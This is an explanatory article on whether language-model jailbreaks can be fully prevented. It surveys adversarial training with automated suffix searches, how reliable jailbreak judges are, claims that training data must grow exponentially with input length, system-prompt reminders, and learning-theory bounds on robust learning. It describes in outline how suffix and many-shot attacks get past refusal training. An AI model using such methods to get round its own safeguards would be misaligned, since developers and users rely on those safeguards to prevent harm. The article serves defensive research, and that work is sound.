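# Can jailbreaks be fully prevented? Input length, adversarial training data and the impossibility arguments

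## Jailbreaks, adversarial training and input length

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, such as a chatbot or coding agent, produce output its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. The input may use a fictional frame, a translation, a long run of examples, or a string of characters no person would think of typing. Developers train against the attacks they know, and attackers come up with new ones. Researchers have offered both proofs and experiments on whether this cycle can end and whether longer inputs make jailbreaks harder to prevent.

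### Tokens, probabilities and context length

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words such as "cat" or parts of longer words. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for Gemini programmers, estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the input and the earlier tokens of the answer. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. Refusal is therefore a matter of degree.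 Given a harmful request, a well-trained model puts nearly all its probability on answers that decline and perhaps a very small amount on answers that comply. An attack alters the input to increase that small amount.

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. With an illustrative vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion inputs of two tokens and 10<sup>500</sup> inputs of 100 tokens, far more than any training set could hold. This alone doesn't settle whether adversarial training can prevent all jailbreaks, because a model can learn a rule that extends to inputs outside its training data.

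Context length is the number of tokens a model takes into account at once. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, these include the user's latest question, the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, images, the results of tools the model has used, and the answer the model is writing.

Leading models now have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000, or roughly 550,000 to 740,000 English words by Google's rule of thumb. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 million tokens for a model released in September 2026, and EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2...* (2026) reports the same figure for its successor. Alibaba's flagship has a window of similar size, according to TechNode's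 *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026).

A few smaller companies offer models that can draw on more text. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the start-up Subquadratic sells a model with a 4-million-token window. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) describes a model that can draw on up to 120 million tokens, though it does so by picking relevant passages out of a built-in memory.

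Subquadratic's chief executive told Dotson that the firms it works with usually stop at 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when the model accepts a million, though the figure needs some caution because he sells longer windows. Models also get worse at recalling and using what is in the window as it fills, a decline that Anthropic calls "context rot". But attackers have no reason to stay within the usual limit, and if developers check a defence only on short inputs, most of the window remains untested.

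### What counts as a success

A jailbreak is defined by what the developer trained the model to refuse, which may differ from what is harmful. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, divide defence into defining unsafe output, by written rules or by examples, and then enforcing that definition. Harmful output can slip through because the definition omits it or because the enforcement fails. Only the second failure is a jailbreak in the strict sense, although both can cause the same harm.

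Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under the attack, according to a stated judge. The judge is nearly always a program, because expert human graders are slow and expensive. It may be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model given grading instructions.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared both types of judge with the majority votes of human graders on 596 model responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three chat models used as judges had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94,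 but a recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

Judges' errors can greatly change the reported attack success rate. The measured rate equals the true rate times recall, divided by precision. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on half of all requests and the judges perform as they did for Gao. The measured rate would then be about 58% with the classifier, between 35% and 40% with the best chat model, and between 3% and 4% with the worst.

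False alarms matter most when the true success rate is low, as it would be if jailbreaks were almost fully prevented. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in ten will give a 10% success rate against a model that never gives a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that this bias can distort a comparison between two models when the judge errs more often on one of them. The requests can also be flawed. An earlier study found its highest success rate, above 0.80, on requests about political activity put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2026 paper argues that this conclusion is misleading because prompts listed as "harmful" may not be harmful.

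*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six widely used procedures for judging jailbreaks on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES agreed best with the human labels on both sets, and two older procedures, StrongReject and HarmBench, also did consistently well. But the six define success differently, so success rates from different studies may not be comparable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, over 100 harmful behaviours, high agreement among judges did not consistently mean high accuracy, so polling several judges does not guarantee a correct verdict.

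### Adversarial training

Ordinary safety training shows a model harmful requests, mostly in plain wording, together with refusals. Adversarial training adds requests that an attack has already altered. In its standard form it is a loop:

1. Take the current model and a harmful request, and run an automated search for extra text that makes the model likely to comply.
2. Train the model to refuse the request with the extra text attached.
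3. Train the same model on ordinary requests with good answers, so that it stays useful.
4. Go back to the first step with the changed model.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the second and third steps as a single quantity, the loss, which training makes as small as it can. In slightly simplified notation the problem is:

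$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,h,\,r)\in D_{\text{harm}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x\oplus s)\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,\,v)\in D_{\text{use}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\min_\theta$ means choosing them to make the whole expression as small as possible. The expression $p_\theta(r \mid x\oplus s)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $r$ to the input $x\oplus s$, where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. $D_{\text{harm}}$ is a collection of harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ that an attacker would want and a refusal $r$. The attack text $s$, a suffix of $m$ tokens, comes from the first step of the loop, which searches for the suffix that makes $h$ most probable under the current model. $D_{\text{use}}$ is a collection of ordinary requests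 $u$ with good answers $v$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a collection.

The term $-\log p$ (with the natural logarithm) is a penalty that shrinks as the probability $p$ of the desired answer rises. It is about 4.6 at $p=0.01$ and about 0.1 at $p=0.9$. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusals under attack count relative to usefulness. At $\alpha=0$ only usefulness counts, while at $\alpha=1$ only refusals under attack count, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

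The loop has to repeat because $s$ depends on $\theta$. Once training has changed the parameters, the old suffix may do nothing while a new one works. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless rule that an output is "unsafe" if and only if it contains the word "purple". Three small open models learned from examples to avoid the word, and did so on every ordinary test question. Suffixes from an automated search brought the word back at least 96% of the time. The researchers then trained each model against ten such suffixes, and all three resisted ten new suffixes that the search had built against the earlier version of the model. When the search ran again on the newly trained models, the share of answers without the word fell to 8.7% for one and to zero for another. The third model resisted when the search used the prompt format from the model's training, but its share fell to 7.7%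 when the search dropped that format.

Defence made the attack harder in this experiment. On one of the models, the search needed a suffix of 20 tokens and 100 steps before any defence, at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps after the first round of training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after the adversarial round. A single round with ten suffixes is little adversarial training, and the attacker had full access to the models' parameters, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have. The result explains why nobody stops after one round, but it does not show what many rounds would achieve.

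Fu and colleagues point out that the first step of adversarial training, the search for an attack, takes a great deal of memory and time when the suffix is long, because the search space grows with every token added. Running the model on long inputs also takes more computation. Dotson notes that in the usual design, doubling the number of tokens quadruples the work for the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. To save effort, some developers search over the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, where small continuous changes are possible, instead of over the tokens themselves. Because short attacks take less work to find and train on, developers would like to know whether training on them protects against long ones.

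### O, Omega and Theta

Theorists use three symbols to describe how a quantity grows with the length $n$ of an input. All three ignore constant factors and small values of $n$.

$O$ notation gives an upper bound: a computation takes $O(n)$ steps if, from some input length onwards, the number of steps is at most a fixed multiple of $n$. For example, $3n+20$ is $O(n)$ because it is at most $5n$ whenever $n$ is 10 or more. At $n=10$ both are 50, and at $n=100$ they are 320 and 500.

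$\Omega$ (Omega) denotes a lower bound. If a learner needs $\Omega(2^n)$ training examples, it needs at least some fixed positive multiple of $2^n$ once $n$ is large enough. If that multiple is one eighth, the learner needs at least 128 examples at $n=10$ and 131,072 at $n=20$.

$\Theta$ (Theta) gives both an upper and a lower bound. For example, a quantity that always lies between $2\sqrt{n}$ and $3\sqrt{n}$ is $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$. It is between 20 and 30 at $n=100$ and between 40 and 60 at $n=400$, so making the input four times as long only doubles both bounds.

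An upper bound of $O(2^n)$ on the data a method uses does not prove that this much data is necessary. Proving that requires a lower bound that holds for every method. The constants hidden by the notation also matter. A data requirement that grows in proportion to $n$ may still be impractical if the constant factor is a billion, and an exponential one may be harmless at every length anyone uses if the constant factor or the growth rate is small enough.

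### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether developers can prevent jailbreaks often mix up four questions. The most abstract is whether a jailbreak exists. The answer is yes if even one of the 10<sup>500</sup> inputs in the earlier illustration jailbreaks the model, and a mathematician may prove that such an input exists without being able to identify it.

A jailbreak that would take centuries of computing to find still exists, but it poses little danger. Whether an attacker can find a jailbreak depends on the attack budget, meaning the limit on the attacker's tokens, attempts or computing power, and on what the attacker can see of the model. The rising suffix lengths and step counts in the "purple" experiment measure how hard jailbreaks are to find.

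An attack success rate is meant to measure how often an attack works, so it has to be stated with the number of attempts allowed per request. An attack with a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try has a success rate of 1% if one try is allowed, and about 63% if a hundred are allowed and any success counts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) rightly treats such choices about attempts and aggregation separately from the judge's accuracy, since even a perfect judge would produce both figures.

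The harm from a jailbreak also depends on the output, since a model may break its rules and produce a recipe that is vague, wrong or available in any library. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* cites earlier work that separates violating a safeguard from giving an informative and reliable answer. A judge that checks only for the absence of a refusal counts both as successful jailbreaks. The "purple" attacks did no harm, although they worked nearly every time and could be run with a university laboratory's resources.

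Rivasseau claims that the number of training examples a developer needs to cover harmful behaviour grows exponentially with input length. Su, Kempe and Ullrich offer a statistical proof that, under reasonable assumptions, no developer can eliminate jailbreaks.

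## The claim that training examples must grow exponentially with input length

In November 2025 Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University published a short paper on keeping control of a language model as a conversation grows. Rivasseau (2025), in *LLM Reinforcement in Context*, writes $a_t(l)$ for the number of training examples a developer needs to "effectively cover all possible cases of jailbreak and abuse" in a context of $l$ tokens, and gives it a lower bound:

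$$a_t(l) = \Omega(k^l), \qquad k > 1$$

Rivasseau gives no value for $k$, but even one barely above 1 would make full coverage infeasible at the input lengths current models accept. With $k = 1.001$, $k^l$ is about 2.7 at 1,000 tokens and about 10<sup>434</sup> at a million.

The paper contains no proof of the bound. It cites earlier work on the length of a model's answers and adds that "this generalizes to long contexts". A follow-up from December, *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (Rivasseau, 2025), repeats the bound and claims that safety filters would also need exponentially more training data as inputs grow, but offers no proof of either.

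### The papers behind the claim

The work on answer length is *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, by Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025). They wanted to test whether a model can give a harmful answer to a particular prompt with more than a chosen probability. A single prompt can produce far too many different answers to check one by one. If the software draws each token from the ten most likely, there are 100 possible answers of two tokens and 10<sup>20</sup> of 20 tokens.

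In this count, the prompt stays fixed and the work of testing a finished model grows. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could train on the harmful answers such a test finds, but they don't estimate how many examples that would take. Rivasseau extends the count from answers to inputs and infers a large training requirement from a large search space, without arguing for either step.

The second step looks doubtful given Lin and colleagues' own results. Their search program explores the most promising answers first and spends at most ten minutes on each prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, it found harmful answers to 24% of 128 prompts under the default settings, and to more than 90% when the software always chose each token from a fixed number of the most likely ones. They also tested a model trained with latent adversarial training, which uses attacks that alter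 numbers inside the model instead of the text. For that model, the search found no harmful answers under the default settings, and found them for only 2.3% of prompts when the software chose from the five most likely tokens. Five choices per token still allow about 95 trillion answers of 20 tokens, and nobody had trained the model on each of them. The search may well have missed some harmful answers because of its time limit, but training on every answer individually can't explain the low figure.

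Rivasseau also writes that exponential growth in training data led researchers to conclude that jailbreaks are unpreventable under reasonable assumptions, and cites *Mission Impossible* by Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024). That paper came out a year before the one by Lin and colleagues. Its theorem concerns how a model spreads probability over harmful and safe answers, and doesn't involve the number of training examples or the input length. In their discussion, Su and colleagues call the size of the safety-training dataset crucial because it affects how many safe answers a model has available. They don't derive a required size, and they say their framework may not fully cover conversations of several rounds, among other cases.

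### Covering every input

The number of possible inputs makes the claim look plausible. With the earlier vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible inputs of ten tokens, and a training set of a trillion examples would contain only one in every 10<sup>38</sup> of them. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but if we leave out the gibberish, the growth is slower but still exponential. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would be 10 billion sensible inputs of ten tokens and 10<sup>100</sup> of a hundred.

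Whether a developer needs to train on every input depends on how regular the pattern of harmful inputs is. Suppose somebody labelled every input harmful or harmless by tossing a coin. Knowing the labels of a billion inputs would not help the model predict the next one, so it would have to guess, with a 50% chance of being wrong. To bring the average error down to 1%, the developer would need to train on 98% of all inputs, because guessing on the other 2% produces an error of 1%. Rivasseau's bound is correct for such an arbitrary labelling, with $k$ equal to the size of the vocabulary.

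*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves a related result about learning people's preferences between answers. If the possible preferences include every combination of choices over arbitrarily many pairs of answers, no learning method succeeds with any finite number of examples. The condition concerns the variety of possible preferences, not the length of the input.

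### Learning a rule

Harmfulness is much more predictable than a coin toss. A request for bomb-making instructions is still harmful when someone rephrases it, and a model can learn this pattern.

For the simplest possible example, suppose an input is harmful if and only if it contains one forbidden token. The learner knows this but doesn't know which token it is, so there are $V$ possible rules, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The learner sees $m$ random inputs with correct labels and picks any rule that fits them all. The number of examples it needs follows in three steps:

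1. Call a rule bad if it mislabels more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
2. There are fewer than $V$ bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits every example is below $Ve^{-\varepsilon m}$.
3. To keep this probability at or below a chosen $\delta$, the learner needs

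$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln V + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Learning theorists call this the finite-class bound. For $V = 100{,}000$, an error of at most 1% ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), it gives $(11.51 + 3.00)/0.01$, or about 1,450 examples. The input length $l$ does not appear in the formula, so that many examples are enough whether inputs have ten tokens or a million, provided the training examples come from the same source as the inputs the learner will face.

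More complicated rules need more data. If the forbidden item is a phrase of five tokens, there are $V^5$ possible rules and the bound rises to about 6,060 examples. If a token is forbidden only at one particular position, there are $V \times l$ rules, and the bound is about 2,830 for inputs of a million tokens. The same formula covers the coin-toss case, where there are $2^{V^l}$ ways to label the inputs. The logarithm of that number is $V^l \ln 2$, so the bound grows exponentially with input length.

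### How much data transformers need

Nearly all real language models are transformers, which predict the next token by weighing the earlier tokens against one another, rather than by choosing from a short list of rules. Theorists have studied how many examples a transformer needs before its error on training data is a good guide to its error on new data of the same kind. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) proves a bound that does not depend on input length, improving on an earlier one by Edelman and colleagues that grew with the logarithm of the length. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025) refines this line of work for tasks that require combining information from across a long context.

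*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a bound of the same form as the one for the forbidden token, with $\ln V$ replaced by roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of values each can take. Input length again doesn't appear in the bound, but for a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the finite-class formula gives about 9 trillion examples at a 1% error. That many would be enough, but models may need far fewer. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe rates of growth and don't yet give realistic numbers for particular models.

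They do find an exponential, but it applies to models trained on short strings and then given longer ones. Training on strings shorter than a threshold length $C$, which is determined by the size of the model and of its alphabet, gives no guarantee about longer strings. If the training strings are only $C$ symbols long, the bound on the number of examples includes a factor of $s^C$, where $s$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet. With two symbols and a threshold of 20, this factor is about a million. Doubling the length of the training strings to 40 reduces it to less than two.

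The remedy in this case is longer examples, not exponentially more of them. Henry and colleagues found the same trade-off in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that the number of training examples is often not the critical factor in handling longer inputs. Long inputs can still be a serious difficulty. Henry and colleagues' guarantee covers a simplified transformer with limited precision, and they cite a proof that for more expressive transformers, the necessary length of training examples can grow faster than any computable function of the model's complexity.

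### Average error and inputs an attacker chooses

All these bounds limit the average error over randomly drawn inputs, so they guarantee little when an attacker chooses the input. An error rate of one per cent across 10<sup>50</sup> inputs leaves 10<sup>48</sup> failures, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

A learner can even meet the 1% average error target while letting nearly every harmful input through. About one in 10,000 random ten-token inputs contains the forbidden token. A learner that has identified the wrong token as forbidden misses nearly all of these and flags about as many harmless inputs, so it mislabels only about two inputs in 10,000.

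For a rule this simple, more data solves the problem. Choosing any wrong token produces an error of about 0.0002, so a learner with an error below 0.0001 must have found the right one. The formula gives about 145,000 examples to reach that error, after which the learner classifies inputs of any length correctly. If the random inputs have 100 tokens, the forbidden token appears about ten times as often and about 14,500 examples are enough. Longer inputs reduce the number of examples needed here, so the exponential claim cannot hold for every definition of harm.

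The claim could still hold for harmfulness as developers define it, which nobody has written down as a short rule. In a richer set of rules, a wrong rule may differ from the right one on only a handful of inputs, which random examples will almost never include. If the learner must get all 10<sup>50</sup> inputs right, the finite-class bound alone guarantees this only with more than 10<sup>51</sup> examples, which is more than there are inputs. To prove the claim, Rivasseau would have to show that real harmfulness is so irregular that no method can learn it from less data. Theorists of robust learning have proved lower bounds of this kind for some simpler problems.

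In practice, a small number of examples can give some protection even against chosen inputs. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, took 100 harmful requests and a jailbreak version of each. A frozen copy of the model received the plain request, which it would normally refuse, while the model in training received the jailbreak version and learned to respond as the frozen copy would. On 100 different requests, the success rate of ready-made jailbreaks fell from 32–38% to 0–1% across three small open models.

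The researchers then trained an attacking model against each defended one. It still succeeded only about 1% of the time, compared with 97% on average against the undefended models. A hundred examples plainly did not cover the attacks it could generate. But no successes in 100 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The attacker also trained for only a fixed number of rounds, and the experiment did not vary input length.

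### System prompts and reminders

Rivasseau's second argument concerns the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context. Its length $s$ is fixed, so its share of a context of $l$ tokens shrinks as the context grows:

$$\lim_{l\to\infty}\frac{s}{l}=0$$

A system prompt of 1,000 tokens makes up 10% of a 10,000-token context and 0.1% of a million-token one. Rivasseau infers that its influence on the model shrinks too, and proposes inserting a reminder of $s_i$ tokens after every $t$ tokens. With an initial system prompt of $s_p$ tokens, the developer's share of the text becomes

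$$\frac{s}{l}=\frac{s_p}{l}+\frac{s_i}{t}$$

which approaches $s_i/t$ instead of zero. A 50-token reminder every 1,000 tokens would keep the share at 5% or more, at a cost of 50,000 tokens in a context of a million. The developer can raise the share at will, and from this Rivasseau concludes that reminders should give "arbitrarily strong security guarantees".

The arithmetic is right, but neither paper shows that a part of the text has influence in proportion to its length. The December paper says that the model's "attention" to the system prompt falls in proportion to the prompt's share of the text, but doesn't measure this. Attention is the set of weights a transformer gives to earlier tokens, and these depend on what the tokens are. If each token of a 1,000-token system prompt received 1,000 times the weight of any other token, the prompt would get half of all the attention in a million-token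 context. At ten million tokens it would get about 9%, so Rivasseau is right about the limit in this example, but we can infer little from it about the context lengths people use. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what determines the answer.

Rivasseau reports no experiment. The only evidence for reminders in either paper comes from one that Anthropic added to long conversations with its Claude models in September and October 2025. Users complained that it kept returning the chatbot to its standard personality, and Rivasseau takes these complaints as a sign that the reminder worked. The complaints may show that reminders affect tone, but they do not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

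Later studies have tested reminders more carefully, but they measured whether a model keeps its usual manner, not whether it refuses harmful requests. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of people using AI agents, most of them for programming. They stopped each session at several points and asked a model questions such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

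Models departed further from their usual manner after the real sessions than after filler of the same length, which is hard to explain by dilution. The change was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. It also varied widely among newer models, with Anthropic's Opus 5 changing most and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly at all, although dilution by length would be the same for both. The size of the change is uncertain because the judge models gave different results, some even differing on its direction.

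A single reminder of about 78 tokens, placed just before the question, returned nearly all the models in the study to their usual manner. In a context of 30,000 characters, that is about 1% of the text. Part of the effect may come from the interruption itself, because an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked as well as the reminder in tests of whether models kept to a required output format.

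*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested repeated reminders in simulated conversations where a model had to stay in an assigned character. Scores fell by about five points between checkpoints when there was no reminder and changed by less than one point when there was one. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of reminders, because the intervals without one include the initial drop at the start of each conversation. Giving five reminders instead of three made little difference, although the reminders then took up considerably more of the text.

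A text's position in the prompt may matter more than its share of the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence against attacks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It adds one short exchange, in which the assistant refuses, at the end of the prompt. This exchange stays the same length however long the attack is, so its share of the prompt tends to zero, just as the system prompt's does. If share alone determined influence, a long enough attack would make this defence useless.

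## What learning theory proves about the data needed for robustness

In the earlier example, a learner that picks the wrong forbidden token has an average error of about 0.02% on random ten-token inputs. But an attacker who can replace one token can make it fail on nearly all of them by swapping in the token that is actually forbidden. The learner's robust error, which is its error rate when an attacker can alter each input within a fixed budget, is therefore close to 100%. The number of examples needed to make the robust error small depends on the rule, the data and the attacker. In some proved cases a few examples are enough, in others the number grows exponentially, and in a few no number is enough.

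### Two definitions of robust error

Let $c(x)$ be the correct label of an input $x$, $h(x)$ the label that the learner's rule gives it, and $B_\rho(x)$ the set of inputs the attacker can make from $x$ by changing at most $\rho$ symbols. The average error is the probability of a mistake on a random input, $\Pr_x[h(x)\neq c(x)]$. The robust error is the probability that the attacker can find a mistake somewhere in $B_\rho(x)$. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two versions of it:

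$$R_{\text{fixed}}=\Pr_x\big[\exists z\in B_\rho(x): h(z)\neq c(x)\big]\qquad R_{\text{true}}=\Pr_x\big[\exists z\in B_\rho(x): h(z)\neq c(z)\big]$$

The fixed-label version gives an altered input the label of the original, while the true-label version gives it whatever label is correct after the change. Adding gibberish to a request for bomb-making instructions leaves the request harmful, so the two versions agree. But changing two letters turns "how do I build a bomb" into "how do I build a boat", and the fixed-label version counts helping with the boat as a mistake. The true-label version avoids this problem but requires knowing the correct label of every altered input.

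Gourdeau and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, when inputs are random strings of $n$ bits, an attacker who can change on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits in a string can raise the true-label error from 1% to 50%.

### Data that grows with the square root of the dimension

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a case simple enough that they could calculate almost exactly how much extra data robustness requires. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes. One class scatters around a centre $\theta$, whose coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and the other around $-\theta$. The random scatter in each coordinate can be much larger, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Even so, a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with an average error of at most 1%, because weak evidence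 from many coordinates adds up.

Now let the attacker shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, a fixed number no larger than 1/4. The number of examples $m$ needed for a small robust error then lies between two bounds, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants:

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; m\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The upper bound comes from a learner that averages its examples to estimate the centre. Its estimate is off by about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{m}$ in each coordinate. To classify a new input, it multiplies each coordinate by the matching coordinate of the estimate and adds up the products. The true class contributes about $d$ to this score. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the estimate lowers the score by about $\varepsilon\, d\cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{m}$, which is less than $d$ once $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. If we ignore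 constants, 10,000 coordinates and $\varepsilon=1/4$ require about seven examples, and a million coordinates require about 63.

The lower bound holds for every learning method. With too few examples, each coordinate of the learner's best estimate of the centre is smaller in magnitude than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from every input of the class, which cancels everything the learner has found out and leaves it guessing at random.

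If each token added a fixed number of coordinates, an input four times as long would need about twice as many examples, which is far slower than exponential growth. But this theoretical model fits text poorly, because someone typing a jailbreak replaces or adds whole tokens and can't make a small change to every coordinate. It is closer to a shortcut in adversarial training, where developers search for attacks by adjusting the numbers that represent tokens inside the language model.

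The type of data also matters. In a second model from the same paper, every coordinate is 1 or −1. Learners restricted to weighted sums of the coordinates again need many more examples for robustness, but a learner that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 does not, because rounding undoes small shifts. Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar contrast between image collections. Adversarial training gave about 90% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but 47% on small colour photographs. The network trained on the photographs still fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, and it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly.

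### Exponential growth in the attack budget

The nearest proved relative of Rivasseau's $\Omega(k^l)$ claim concerns strings of $n$ bits and a very simple kind of rule, the monotone conjunction: a string is harmful if and only if certain bits are all 1. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, proved that if the examples are uniformly random strings and the attacker may flip $\rho$ bits, a robust learner needs at least

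$$2^{\kappa\rho}\ \text{examples, for any constant } \kappa<2 \text{ and large enough } n$$

The proof for a budget of five bits uses two possible rules that each require ten bits to be 1, with no bit in common. A random string satisfies a given rule with probability 1/1,024. After 354 random examples, there is still an even chance that no string has satisfied either rule. In that case, every example is labelled "harmless", and the learner cannot tell which rule is correct.

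The attacker has a much easier task. In 62% of random strings, at least five of the ten relevant bits are already 1, and flipping the rest makes the string harmful. The attacker can alter about half of all strings to satisfy exactly one of the two rules, and any label the learner gives such an altered string is wrong under one of them. In the uninformative case, the learner's robust error averaged over the two rules is therefore at least about 25%. Without an attacker, a learner that calls everything harmless has an average error of only 0.1%.

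With a budget of 10 bits, it takes about 363,000 examples to reduce the chance of learning nothing to one half. With 20 bits, it takes about 381 billion. These numbers don't depend on the string's length, provided it is at least four times the budget.

So the exponent contains the attack budget, whereas Rivasseau's contains the input length. The two are interchangeable only if the budget grows in proportion to the length. If an attacker may flip one bit in every hundred, the lower bound is just under $2^{n/50}$, or $k^n$ with $k$ about 1.014. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that a polynomial number of examples is enough if the budget grows no faster than the logarithm of the length, which for a million bits is about 20 in base 2.

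The 2022 paper extends the polynomial result to decision lists, which are chains of "if this, then harmless; otherwise, if that, then harmful". The proved polynomial is too large to be practical, because the power of $n$ is in the dozens even for the simplest lists on uniformly random strings. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could reduce that power.

The exponential lower bound relies on harmful inputs being so rare that random sampling almost never finds one. But developers collect harmful requests on purpose. Suppose they had 20 random harmful strings of 1,000 bits. A bit that the rule doesn't mention has about a one-in-a-million chance of being 1 in all 20. By keeping only the bits that are 1 in every string, developers would recover the exact rule more than 99.9% of the time, and no attack would then work at any budget.

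Some rules can be learned without exponentially many examples, even when the examples are uniformly random. Suppose a string is harmful if and only if an odd number of certain chosen bits are 1. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on half of all strings, so each random example eliminates any given wrong candidate with probability one half. For strings of 1,000 bits there are $2^{1000}$ candidates, and about 1,005 examples identify the right one with 95% confidence. The learner again has the exact rule, so its robust error is zero.

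At the other extreme, even an unlimited number of examples may not be enough. Suppose one rule labels a string harmful when its first bit is 1, another when its second bit is 1, and the two bits are always equal in the training data. Both rules fit all the data, but they give different answers once an attacker flips one of these bits. Gourdeau and colleagues used this kind of construction to prove that, without assumptions about where the data comes from, no learner can efficiently learn a non-trivial set of rules against an attacker who changes a single bit. The same could happen to a language model if harmful requests in its training data always shared some irrelevant feature, such as being in English.

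### When altered inputs keep their label

These difficulties arise under the true-label version of robust error, where the learner may not know the correct label of an altered input. Under the fixed-label version, a harmful example stays harmful however the attacker alters it within the budget. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) used this version in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* to study which sets of rules are robustly learnable.

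The answer depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For example, the set of all rules of the form "harmful if the number is above some threshold" has VC dimension 1, because it can give any single number either label but cannot label a smaller number harmful and a larger one harmless. A set of rules is learnable in the ordinary sense, whatever the data, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

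Montasser and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, but the learner must be free to output a rule from outside the set. They constructed a set with a VC dimension of at most 1 where a learner confined to the set fails with any number of examples. Their own method takes a vote:

1. Take many small subsets of the training data. For each, choose a rule that correctly labels every altered form of the examples in it.
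2. Combine these rules, giving more weight to altered inputs that earlier rules got wrong, until a majority is right on every altered form of every training example.
3. The vote depends on only a small part of the training data. If it fits all the rest as well, this is unlikely to be luck, so it will probably work on new inputs too.

The general bound on the number of examples is exponential in the VC dimension $v$. There is a better bound if the attacker can turn each input into at most $k$ others. When some rule in the set has no robust error, the number of examples needed for a robust error of $\varepsilon$ is then roughly

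$$\frac{v\log k}{\varepsilon}$$

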